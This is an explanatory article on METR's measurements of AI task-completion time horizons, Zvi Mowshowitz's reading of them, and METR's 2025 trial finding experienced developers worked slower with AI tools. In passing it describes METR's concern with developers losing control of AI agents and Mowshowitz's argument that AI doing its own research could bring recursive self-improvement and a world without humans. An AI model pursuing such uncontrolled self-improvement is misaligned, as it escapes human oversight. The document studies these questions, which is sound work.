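# Zvi Mowshowitz on METR's task-horizon measurements and developer productivity study

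## How does METR measure the length of tasks that AI can complete?

In 2025 the nonprofit METR published two measurements of AI in software work that seemed to conflict. In March it reported that the length of software task an AI agent can complete had been doubling about every seven months. (An AI agent is a language model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps.) In July it reported a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower when they could use AI tools. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the first result as a sign of very fast progress, and the second as surprising but narrow in scope.

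Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter mostly about AI that includes a long weekly update. He quotes other people at length, trimming the quotes for readability, and adds his own verdicts. He thinks that if anyone builds AI smarter than humans with anything like present methods, it will probably kill everyone, so he has more than a commercial interest in how fast AI is improving.

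METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Most of its past work measured what agents can do on a computer. METR is funded by donations and reports that it has accepted no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually of similar difficulty. New models fail most of them at first, but later models solve nearly all of them, and the score then carries little information. Scores from different benchmarks also can't be compared directly, which makes it hard to measure progress from, say, 2019 to 2025. To address these problems, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a common scale based on how long a task takes a skilled human. An agent's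 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent has an even chance of success.

David Rein, one of the co-authors, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, why METR measures length rather than difficulty in some broader sense. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at errands a little harder than booking a flight. Ranking tasks by how few people can do them misses that gap. Rein's intuition was that the time a task takes people who already have the expertise comes closer to the number of actions it requires, though he admitted that this number is hard to pin down.

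### The tasks and the human times

The March 2025 suite held 170 tasks from three sources. The largest source, with 97 tasks, was HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), whose software problems take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 for the suite. These are called Software Atomic Actions and are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task might be to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a financial backtesting tool run 30 times faster.

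The long-run trend depends on the very short tasks, even though they look trivial. GPT-3, from 2020, failed every task longer than a minute, so without the very short ones METR could not have placed any model from before 2023 on the scale.

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR paid skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks. They worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, baseliners used the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own staff timed the few-second tasks in a web app built for precise timing. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

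METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the geometric mean limits how much one slow worker can raise the result. A lead author of the paper estimated in a METR (2026) piece on the method's limits that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

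METR excluded failed attempts, which left 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues did this because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on quickly to the next task. But if the people who finish a hard task tend to be the quick ones, the recorded length is too short and the agents get too little credit. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated one. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR set the length at eight hours and used their average score as the pass mark.

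These times are for a competent person who has never seen the project before. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Each model ran inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands, returns the results and repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. METR gave the agents the same resources as the baseliners and ran each agent about eight times on each task. It scored every run as a pass or a fail. Where a task produced a graded score, METR set the pass mark at human level, so partial progress on a hard problem usually counted as a fail.

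Success fell steadily as human time rose. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that announced the result, the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks above about four hours. To turn that decline into one number per model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

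$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task, and *t* is the task's length in human time. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. METR fits the other two values to the agent's record of passes and failures. The 50% time horizon is *h*, and the slope β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has an even chance of success. Each task in a group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

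The same curve yields a horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The quarter is there because an 80% success rate means four successes for every failure.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 study, makes a convenient example. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15. Rearranging the second formula gives the slope:

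$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(59/15)} \approx \frac{1.386}{1.370} \approx 1.01$$

For a two-hour task, *t* is 120 minutes, so

$$p = \sigma\big(1.01 \times (\ln 59 - \ln 120)\big) \approx \sigma(-0.72) \approx 0.33$$

So the model had about one chance in three. The 15 minutes is rounded, but using 14 or 16 would change the answer by only about a percentage point. Because the slope is so close to 1, the odds of success are roughly the horizon divided by the task length, here 59 to 120. For an eight-hour task, the same method gives about an 11% chance of success.

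The calculation works because METR derives both horizons from a single curve with two adjustable parameters. A change in an agent's results on long tasks can therefore shift its 80% horizon too.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance of success can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts current measurements, gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the agent succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

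### The March 2025 results

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 11 frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. The original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as a round "50 minutes" in the abstract and 59 minutes in the detailed results. The current version adds OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, which slightly changes some other figures. The increase from two seconds to an hour amounts to nearly eleven doublings in six years.

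The horizons fell close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which means they grew exponentially. In the best fit, they doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. That is roughly 3.3-fold growth a year, with a range of about 2.8-fold to 4.4-fold across the interval. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

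The estimate for any one model is much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, with a 95% interval of 32 to 106. The old suite had given 56 minutes, with an interval of 28 to 94. These intervals are too wide for the difference between 50 and 59 minutes to matter. Most of this error comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. A harder selection lowers every model's horizon together, so it has little effect on the slope of the trend.

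It was less clear whether the trend had begun to accelerate. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, or about elevenfold growth a year, and both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were above the long-run trend. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real open-source issues, gave an even shorter doubling time of around 70 days, though Kwa and colleagues suspected that its time estimates were too low for the easy problems, which would make the trend look steeper than it was. They said the gap between recent models and the long-run trend was hard to distinguish from noise. One possible explanation for the gap was that labs had started training models specifically to take long sequences of actions, which could lead to continued improvement or only a one-time gain.

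METR also extended the trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, and 167 hours is eight doublings beyond that. METR's illustration assumed 218 days per doubling, which puts the date 4.8 years later, in autumn 2029. Its fuller analysis had a central estimate of late 2029 and an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Under the faster recent trend, METR estimated a 50% probability that the date would fall in 2027 or early 2028.

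Even large errors in the horizons affect a forecast like this much less than errors in the growth rate. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would slip by only about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. A doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. The interval covers only measurement noise. Kwa and colleagues said that most of their uncertainty was about whether real work resembles the test tasks and whether the growth rate would change.

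### What a time horizon does not mean

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

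The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure does not cover all intellectual work. METR chose these fields partly because its main worries about dangerous AI involve them and partly because a program can check the answers. In later work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Even within software, the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a situation that changes while the agent works. Each additional kind was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, after accounting for task length. However, AI performance improved at similar rates on messy and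 tidy tasks.

By definition, an agent with a one-hour horizon fails half the time on one-hour tasks, so an employer cannot hand it every job under an hour. Some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or better. Taken literally, the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 98% success on tasks of a little over a minute. That figure is doubtful, because Kwa and colleagues judged their task suite too small to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%.

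## What did Mowshowitz conclude from the seven-month doubling, and has it held up?

Mowshowitz subtitled that week's newsletter, *AI #108* (2025), "Straight Line on a Graph" after METR's chart. It opens with a description of the two axes and the seven-month doubling, followed by the comment "Yikes." He concluded that growth at that rate would lead to extreme results within years, and that the ability behind it would not stay confined to code. The first conclusion has held up, and if anything doubling has taken less than seven months, but the second looks much shakier.

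### What he wrote in March 2025

Mowshowitz's passage on METR consists mostly of other people's posts, with little commentary of his own. He noted that the chart covers only coding, not computer use or robotics. He wrote that, as a baseline scenario, the trend "gets really out of hand rather quickly".

In *AI #108*, Mowshowitz wrote that agents outside coding were starting to stay coherent for longer, though not yet reliably. He presumed that an AI that can stay coherent through a long coding task must be able to do so on other tasks too, given suitable scaffolding and prompts, asking "How could it not?" The paragraph is unattributed and directly follows a quotation from someone else, but it is almost certainly Mowshowitz's own because it answers a phrase that Dwarkesh Patel uses earlier in the passage.

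He also mistakenly described the chart as showing the length of task that AIs can "reliably" do, when the headline measure uses a 50% success rate. At 80% success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about a quarter as long. A factor of four is two doublings, so at seven months each, AIs reach a given task length about 14 months later at 80% success than at 50%. That delay matters to anyone planning around a date, but it barely affects the argument about growth, since METR's 80% horizons had been doubling at nearly the same rate.

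Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, doubted that the trend was general. He thought that outside coding, on jobs like editing video or organising a happy hour, AIs could not act as coherent agents "for even short sprints". Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, called the trend insane and the clearest evidence yet about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. But he doubted that the trend would necessarily last or that the tasks represented everything AGI would need. Programming is unusually easy to check and therefore to improve. He said AI could do some one-hour programming tasks but not an hour of therapy or slide-making.

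Others expected the doubling time to shorten. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thought the long-run trend underestimated progress, mainly because labs had learned to let models use more computing power on each problem. He preferred the steeper 2024–2025 trend and predicted that GPT-5, given enough computing power, would beat the long-run trend. But he thought the result was about code, and expected slower progress in other fields. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, called the chart probably the most important piece of evidence about AGI timelines. He thought each doubling should take about 10% less time than the one before, which by his rough calculation led to AGI in 2028.

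### The dates people drew from the line

Wildeford's extrapolation had AI doing day-long tasks within 2027, month-long tasks within 2029 and year-long tasks within 2031. The economist Robin Hanson looked at the same chart and got about eight years for year-long projects, which means 2033. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the wait for any task length is

$$\text{months} = 7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{task length in minutes}}{50}\right)$$

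A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes. Reaching that from 50 minutes takes 11.2 doublings, or 79 months. Reaching a calendar year, which has 8,760 hours, takes 13.4 doublings, or 94 months (7.8 years).

| Task length | Date, counting working hours | Date, counting calendar hours |
|---|---|---|
| One day | January 2027 (8 hours) | December 2027 (24 hours) |
| One month | August 2029 (167 hours) | November 2030 (730 hours) |
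| One year | September 2031 (2,000 hours) | December 2032 (8,760 hours) |

Wildeford's dates fit working hours, while Hanson's date fits calendar hours, which is enough to explain the gap between them. METR counts a month as 167 hours of work, so Wildeford's version is the right one for this chart.

Kokotajlo's shrinking doublings change the picture a good deal. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

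$$70\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})\ \text{months}$$

A working month is about 7.6 doublings away, so the horizon reaches it after 39 months, in May 2028, more than a year ahead of the straight line. The formula never exceeds 70 months however large *n* becomes, which implies an unlimited horizon by the end of 2030. An unlimited horizon could describe an AI that no longer falls behind people as tasks get longer.

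### Growth since March 2025

GPT-5 provided the first good test of the seven-month doubling in August 2025. Its horizon at 50% success was 137 minutes, well above the roughly 85 minutes that the trend predicted, as Brundage had expected. The gain over earlier models was more modest, at about a quarter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compares METR's figures for GPT-5 with the previous records, which were 110 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes at 80%.

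That was still disappointing for anyone expecting explosive growth. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought there were decent arguments for an eight-hour horizon by then. He found a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, which he called somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest measured horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The record at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

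| Model | Date | Reported 50% horizon | Seven-month doubling from 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 2½ hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a work week | under 7 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very rough. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model solved nearly every task in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite took eight hours or longer, and Cotra adds that the human times for many of those were guessed, not measured. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. But measurement noise can't explain the gap between the figure and the seven-month trend, because even the bottom of the interval is about twice what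 that trend predicted.

METR needed much longer tasks to extend the chart, and on 20 November 2026 it published an update that used them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.8 months over the 21 months since February 2025. A 40-hour horizon would have arrived around May 2028 on the seven-month trend, and in autumn 2027 under Kokotajlo's rule, started from seven months.

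This evidence doesn't establish that doubling times are still getting shorter. METR's first paper found a doubling time of 104 days, or 3.4 months, among models released in 2024. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or 3.6 months per doubling, the same as the figure reported in November. A single increase in the growth rate around 2024 explains these numbers about as well as steady acceleration does. Doubling times are also hard to estimate over short periods. Greenblatt's estimate for 2024 was 185 days, compared with METR's 104. Brundage's preference for the recent trend has worked best so far.

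*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The argument was that labs had been scaling up reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) from a small base, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) offers some support from outside METR. It applied the same idea to a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and found that time horizons doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is three times METR's and its growth rate is slower, but both sets of measurements show horizons doubling in less than seven months.

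### How much of the chart survives its critics?

The human completion times have drawn the most detailed criticism. METR treats them as exact, although some are based on very few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

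That is reassuring for Mowshowitz's purposes, because an error of 2.3 times is only about 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by four to eight months, depending on the pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, METR would have underestimated the newest models, and the true trend would be even steeper.

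A more basic objection is that a tenfold increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a flexible curve. On that curve, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models between two and 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

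This could mean that part of the speed-up in METR's original data was an illusion, because models were passing through a range where a longer time horizon took little extra ability. The growth since then is much less in doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, and above that point Fithian's curve is close to the straight line METR assumed. The growth from one hour to a work week therefore looks like a real gain in ability, at least on tasks of this kind.

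Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions whether tasks of this kind resemble ordinary work. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks longer than a minute. Transformer argues that there was a strong case for making this result the headline, since METR itself treats messiness as a difference between its tasks and real jobs. That's a fair point about what the models of early 2025 could do at work, though models have improved a great deal since. It doesn't undermine the growth rate, because METR found similar improvement on messy and tidy tasks.

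### Does skill at long coding tasks carry over?

When Mowshowitz asks "How could it not?", he treats the horizon as a measure of how long an AI can stay coherent on a task. Writing for METR in January 2026, a lead author of the original paper listed a similar idea, that the horizon is how long an AI can work independently, among the common misreadings. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, so a model could raise it by knowing more or making fewer mistakes at each step, without being especially good at staying coherent. Elizabeth Barnes of METR held a view similar to Mowshowitz's in March 2025, that inability to sustain a project was what held AI back in practice, but the chart alone could not settle whether they were right.

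METR's later comparison across fields complicates Mowshowitz's conclusion. An agent can keep to a long plan and still misread the screen, and METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for coding. That gap is five to seven doublings, so even if the horizon for computer use doubles every 3.6 months, it trails coding by about a year and a half to two years.

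The November 2026 update tested a different weakness by including tasks relevant to AI research that depend on judgment and can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review story, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The likely explanation, which is close to Wildeford's 2025 worry, is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can immediately check an answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show.

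Results on office work are more mixed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested the leading models on regular jobs at the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools over many steps, so the result is far from Patel's picture of agents that fall apart almost at once. But the models are still a long way from replacing the staff. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

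The gap exists within AI research too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale that were converted from scores on a broader capability index, not measured by METR. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in whose time is counted could also explain much of the gap. METR's task lengths are for a competent newcomer, who can need many times as long as a project's maintainers, while the companies' figures may assume staff who know the project. That would not explain why Naam found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, though four months is a short record.

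Coding skill has carried over to other work partly and unevenly. Mowshowitz's claim holds in the weak sense that agents able to handle long coding tasks can also keep going on other long tasks. METR's and Epoch's findings do not fit the stronger reading, that agents would do those other tasks comparably well. The findings fit better with Brundage's expectation that progress outside code and mathematics would be rapid, but slower than in those fields.

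### Mowshowitz's later use of the chart

Mowshowitz returned to the graph in 2026 in a mostly playful post called *The Most Important Charts In The World*. He put it first, under the heading "The Original Most Important Chart", and this time he described the success rates correctly, as 50% or 80%. He also had a more specific reason for ranking it so high, which was that if AI keeps managing longer tasks on its own, it is not far from doing its own research and development. That could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn speed up the next round. He thinks nobody knows what happens after that, or whether the resulting world will contain humans.

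This argument can hold even if coding skill doesn't carry over to everything. AI research involves a lot of coding, so AI could speed it up considerably while still being bad at therapy or making slides. But the skill must extend to choosing experiments and judging results, or people will have to keep doing that work. The judgment tasks in METR's November update are directly relevant to whether it does.

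By then Mowshowitz also had METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarised it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. He made only a minor update, saying that he had already made the major ones, and was surprised that so many people, including METR's team, had expected less. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Patel, a sceptic in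 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to a heading in Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on 18 November.

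## What did METR's trial of AI coding tools find?

METR's time horizons come from agents working alone on test tasks, so they can't show how much AI helps a person with real work. To measure that, METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster.

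Earlier experiments had mostly found productivity gains. In one, developers with an AI assistant were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, but that is a small exercise, and similar ones had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Other studies measured real work by lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same job. METR wanted to study real work using a measure that AI could not inflate.

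### How the trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the Haskell language. They had worked on their project for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer first listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work the project needed, divided where possible into tasks of two hours or less. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on the task. Because the developer had already defined the task, AI could not change what counted as one task.

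On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked or none at all. On the rest, they couldn't use generative AI. METR gave them the code editor Cursor and a short training session, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, which later became a point of dispute.

The developers did their tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished change to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and logged how long they had actively worked before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for finishing tasks because a bonus might have tempted them to lower their standards or split the work into smaller pieces. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average.

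METR randomized the 246 tasks, rather than the 16 developers, so every developer worked both with and without AI. If it had allowed AI to eight developers and forbidden it to the other eight, ordinary differences between people and projects could easily have hidden the effect of AI in such small groups. When it later considered designs for a follow-up, METR (2026) noted that randomizing by developer has less statistical power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real effect. The drawback of randomizing tasks is that one task can affect the next, through practice or tiredness.

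### How METR got from completion times to 19%

Some tasks took minutes and others took many hours, so a few hard ones landing in one group could distort a plain comparison of averages. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \widehat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task *i* actually took, and $\widehat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that made the task quicker or slower. The developers made their forecasts before the draw, so the draw could not influence them. The effect of AI is β, on a logarithmic scale, and the percentage change in time is

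$$S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 for β.

Without the correction, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average. Part of that gap arose because random assignment happened to put longer tasks in the AI group. Those tasks were forecast to average 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

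METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for closer answers. Applied to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the various estimates come out as follows:

| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 |
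| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

On such a task, the average developer would come away thinking that AI had saved 20 minutes when it had cost 19.

### The gap between belief and measurement

The measured times came from the developers' own logs, so their overall impression at the end of the trial contradicted what they had recorded for each task. The logs seem to have been accurate, since on the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the logs.

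The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as their expected savings fell.

In a piece on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) wrote that it had considered leading with this gap because the evidence for it was stronger than for the slowdown. The figures are consistent with that, since the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from no effect but about five from the 20% saving that developers remembered. METR still put the slowdown in the headline because it trusted the measurement and worried that playing the result down would mislead people if its own staff were overestimating AI.

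The gap matters beyond these 16 people because asking AI researchers how much AI speeds them up is one proposed way to track whether AI is accelerating its own development. Joel Becker, who co-led the trial, told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that nobody should put much faith in such numbers. He called self-reports unreliable but did not claim that they are always too optimistic, since the trial was too small to show that.

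### Could the method have produced the slowdown?

Becker said that when the data first came in, the team thought it couldn't be true and watched many hours of recordings to look for a fault. Becker and colleagues judged six possible explanations unlikely:

- **An unfamiliar editor.** Developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still had a slowdown of 24%.
- **Breaking the rules, or ignoring the AI.** Reviewers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings. Where developers could use AI, they did so in about five cases out of six.
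- **Unfinished tasks.** Developers who completed everything METR had assigned them had a slowdown of 21%.
- **The way METR measured time.** Nobody had reviewed 27 of the changes by the end of the trial, so METR had to fill in their review times. Even extreme assumptions about those times gave slowdowns of between 14% and 23%.
- **The choice of statistical formula.** Four alternatives gave similar results.
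- **Outdated models.** Most developers used models that were at the frontier when they did the work.

These checks did not satisfy Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, published the day after METR's study, Recht (2025) objected to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, because the same 16 people worked in both conditions, with no separate control group. He also argued that the analysis requires a task's time to depend only on whether AI was available for that task. Developers chose the order of their work after tasks were randomly assigned, so practice and tiredness could also have affected the times. He pointed out that METR's equation gives everyone the same percentage speedup or slowdown. He would have preferred plain averages for the two conditions and a public data file.

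The first objection is mostly about terminology. The tasks without AI are the control group, and having the same people do both kinds of task removes many of the differences between people that could distort the results of a trial this small. With random assignment, a single β still estimates the average effect, even if AI helps one developer and hinders another. METR also estimated the effect separately for each developer and found a slowdown for three quarters of them, though these estimates are rough because each developer did only about 15 tasks. The plain averages Recht prefers show a 34% slowdown, which is larger than the one METR reported. METR has since released the full dataset.

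His point about task order is harder to answer. Practice doesn't seem to explain the result, because leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. But if developers tended to do the tasks without AI while they were fresh, tiredness would make the AI tasks look slow even if AI helped. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but admitted they couldn't fully rule it out. Fixing the order in advance would have prevented this problem but made the study somewhat less realistic.

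Recht also relayed Akhil Rao's remark that an interval ending so close to zero is fragile. METR's own checks give this some support. The standard interval starts at 2%, and an alternative method that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider one. These doubts don't make the forecasts accurate, and Recht accepted that people are far too optimistic about productivity gains from AI.

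### Why would AI slow down an expert?

The slowdown is odd because nobody had to use AI. A developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped, which should have kept the average effect near zero or better. Becker and colleagues' first likely cause, over-optimism, explains why developers didn't stop, since people who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it.

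METR had 143 hours of screen recordings labelled in steps of about ten seconds, and 84 hours were good enough to analyse. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. Waiting took about 4%, or five minutes of a 119-minute task, so faster models alone would not have eliminated the slowdown.

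The second likely cause was that the AI was unreliable, which made much of the checking necessary. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes. In a separate test of agents on 18 real tasks from two large projects, METR (2025) found that the code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of problems with tests, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that only checks whether code works would miss those problems.

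The other three likely causes concern the developers and their projects. The developers knew the code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large and complex, and developers reported that the AI made edits in unrelated places. Finally, much of what a maintainer knows is not written down, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay to keep older software working, so the AI couldn't take it into account.

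This list is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. It comes from interviews and from comparisons within small subsets of the tasks, and Becker and colleagues called the list speculative. The case for project size also depends on a comparison with earlier studies, which differed in many other ways.

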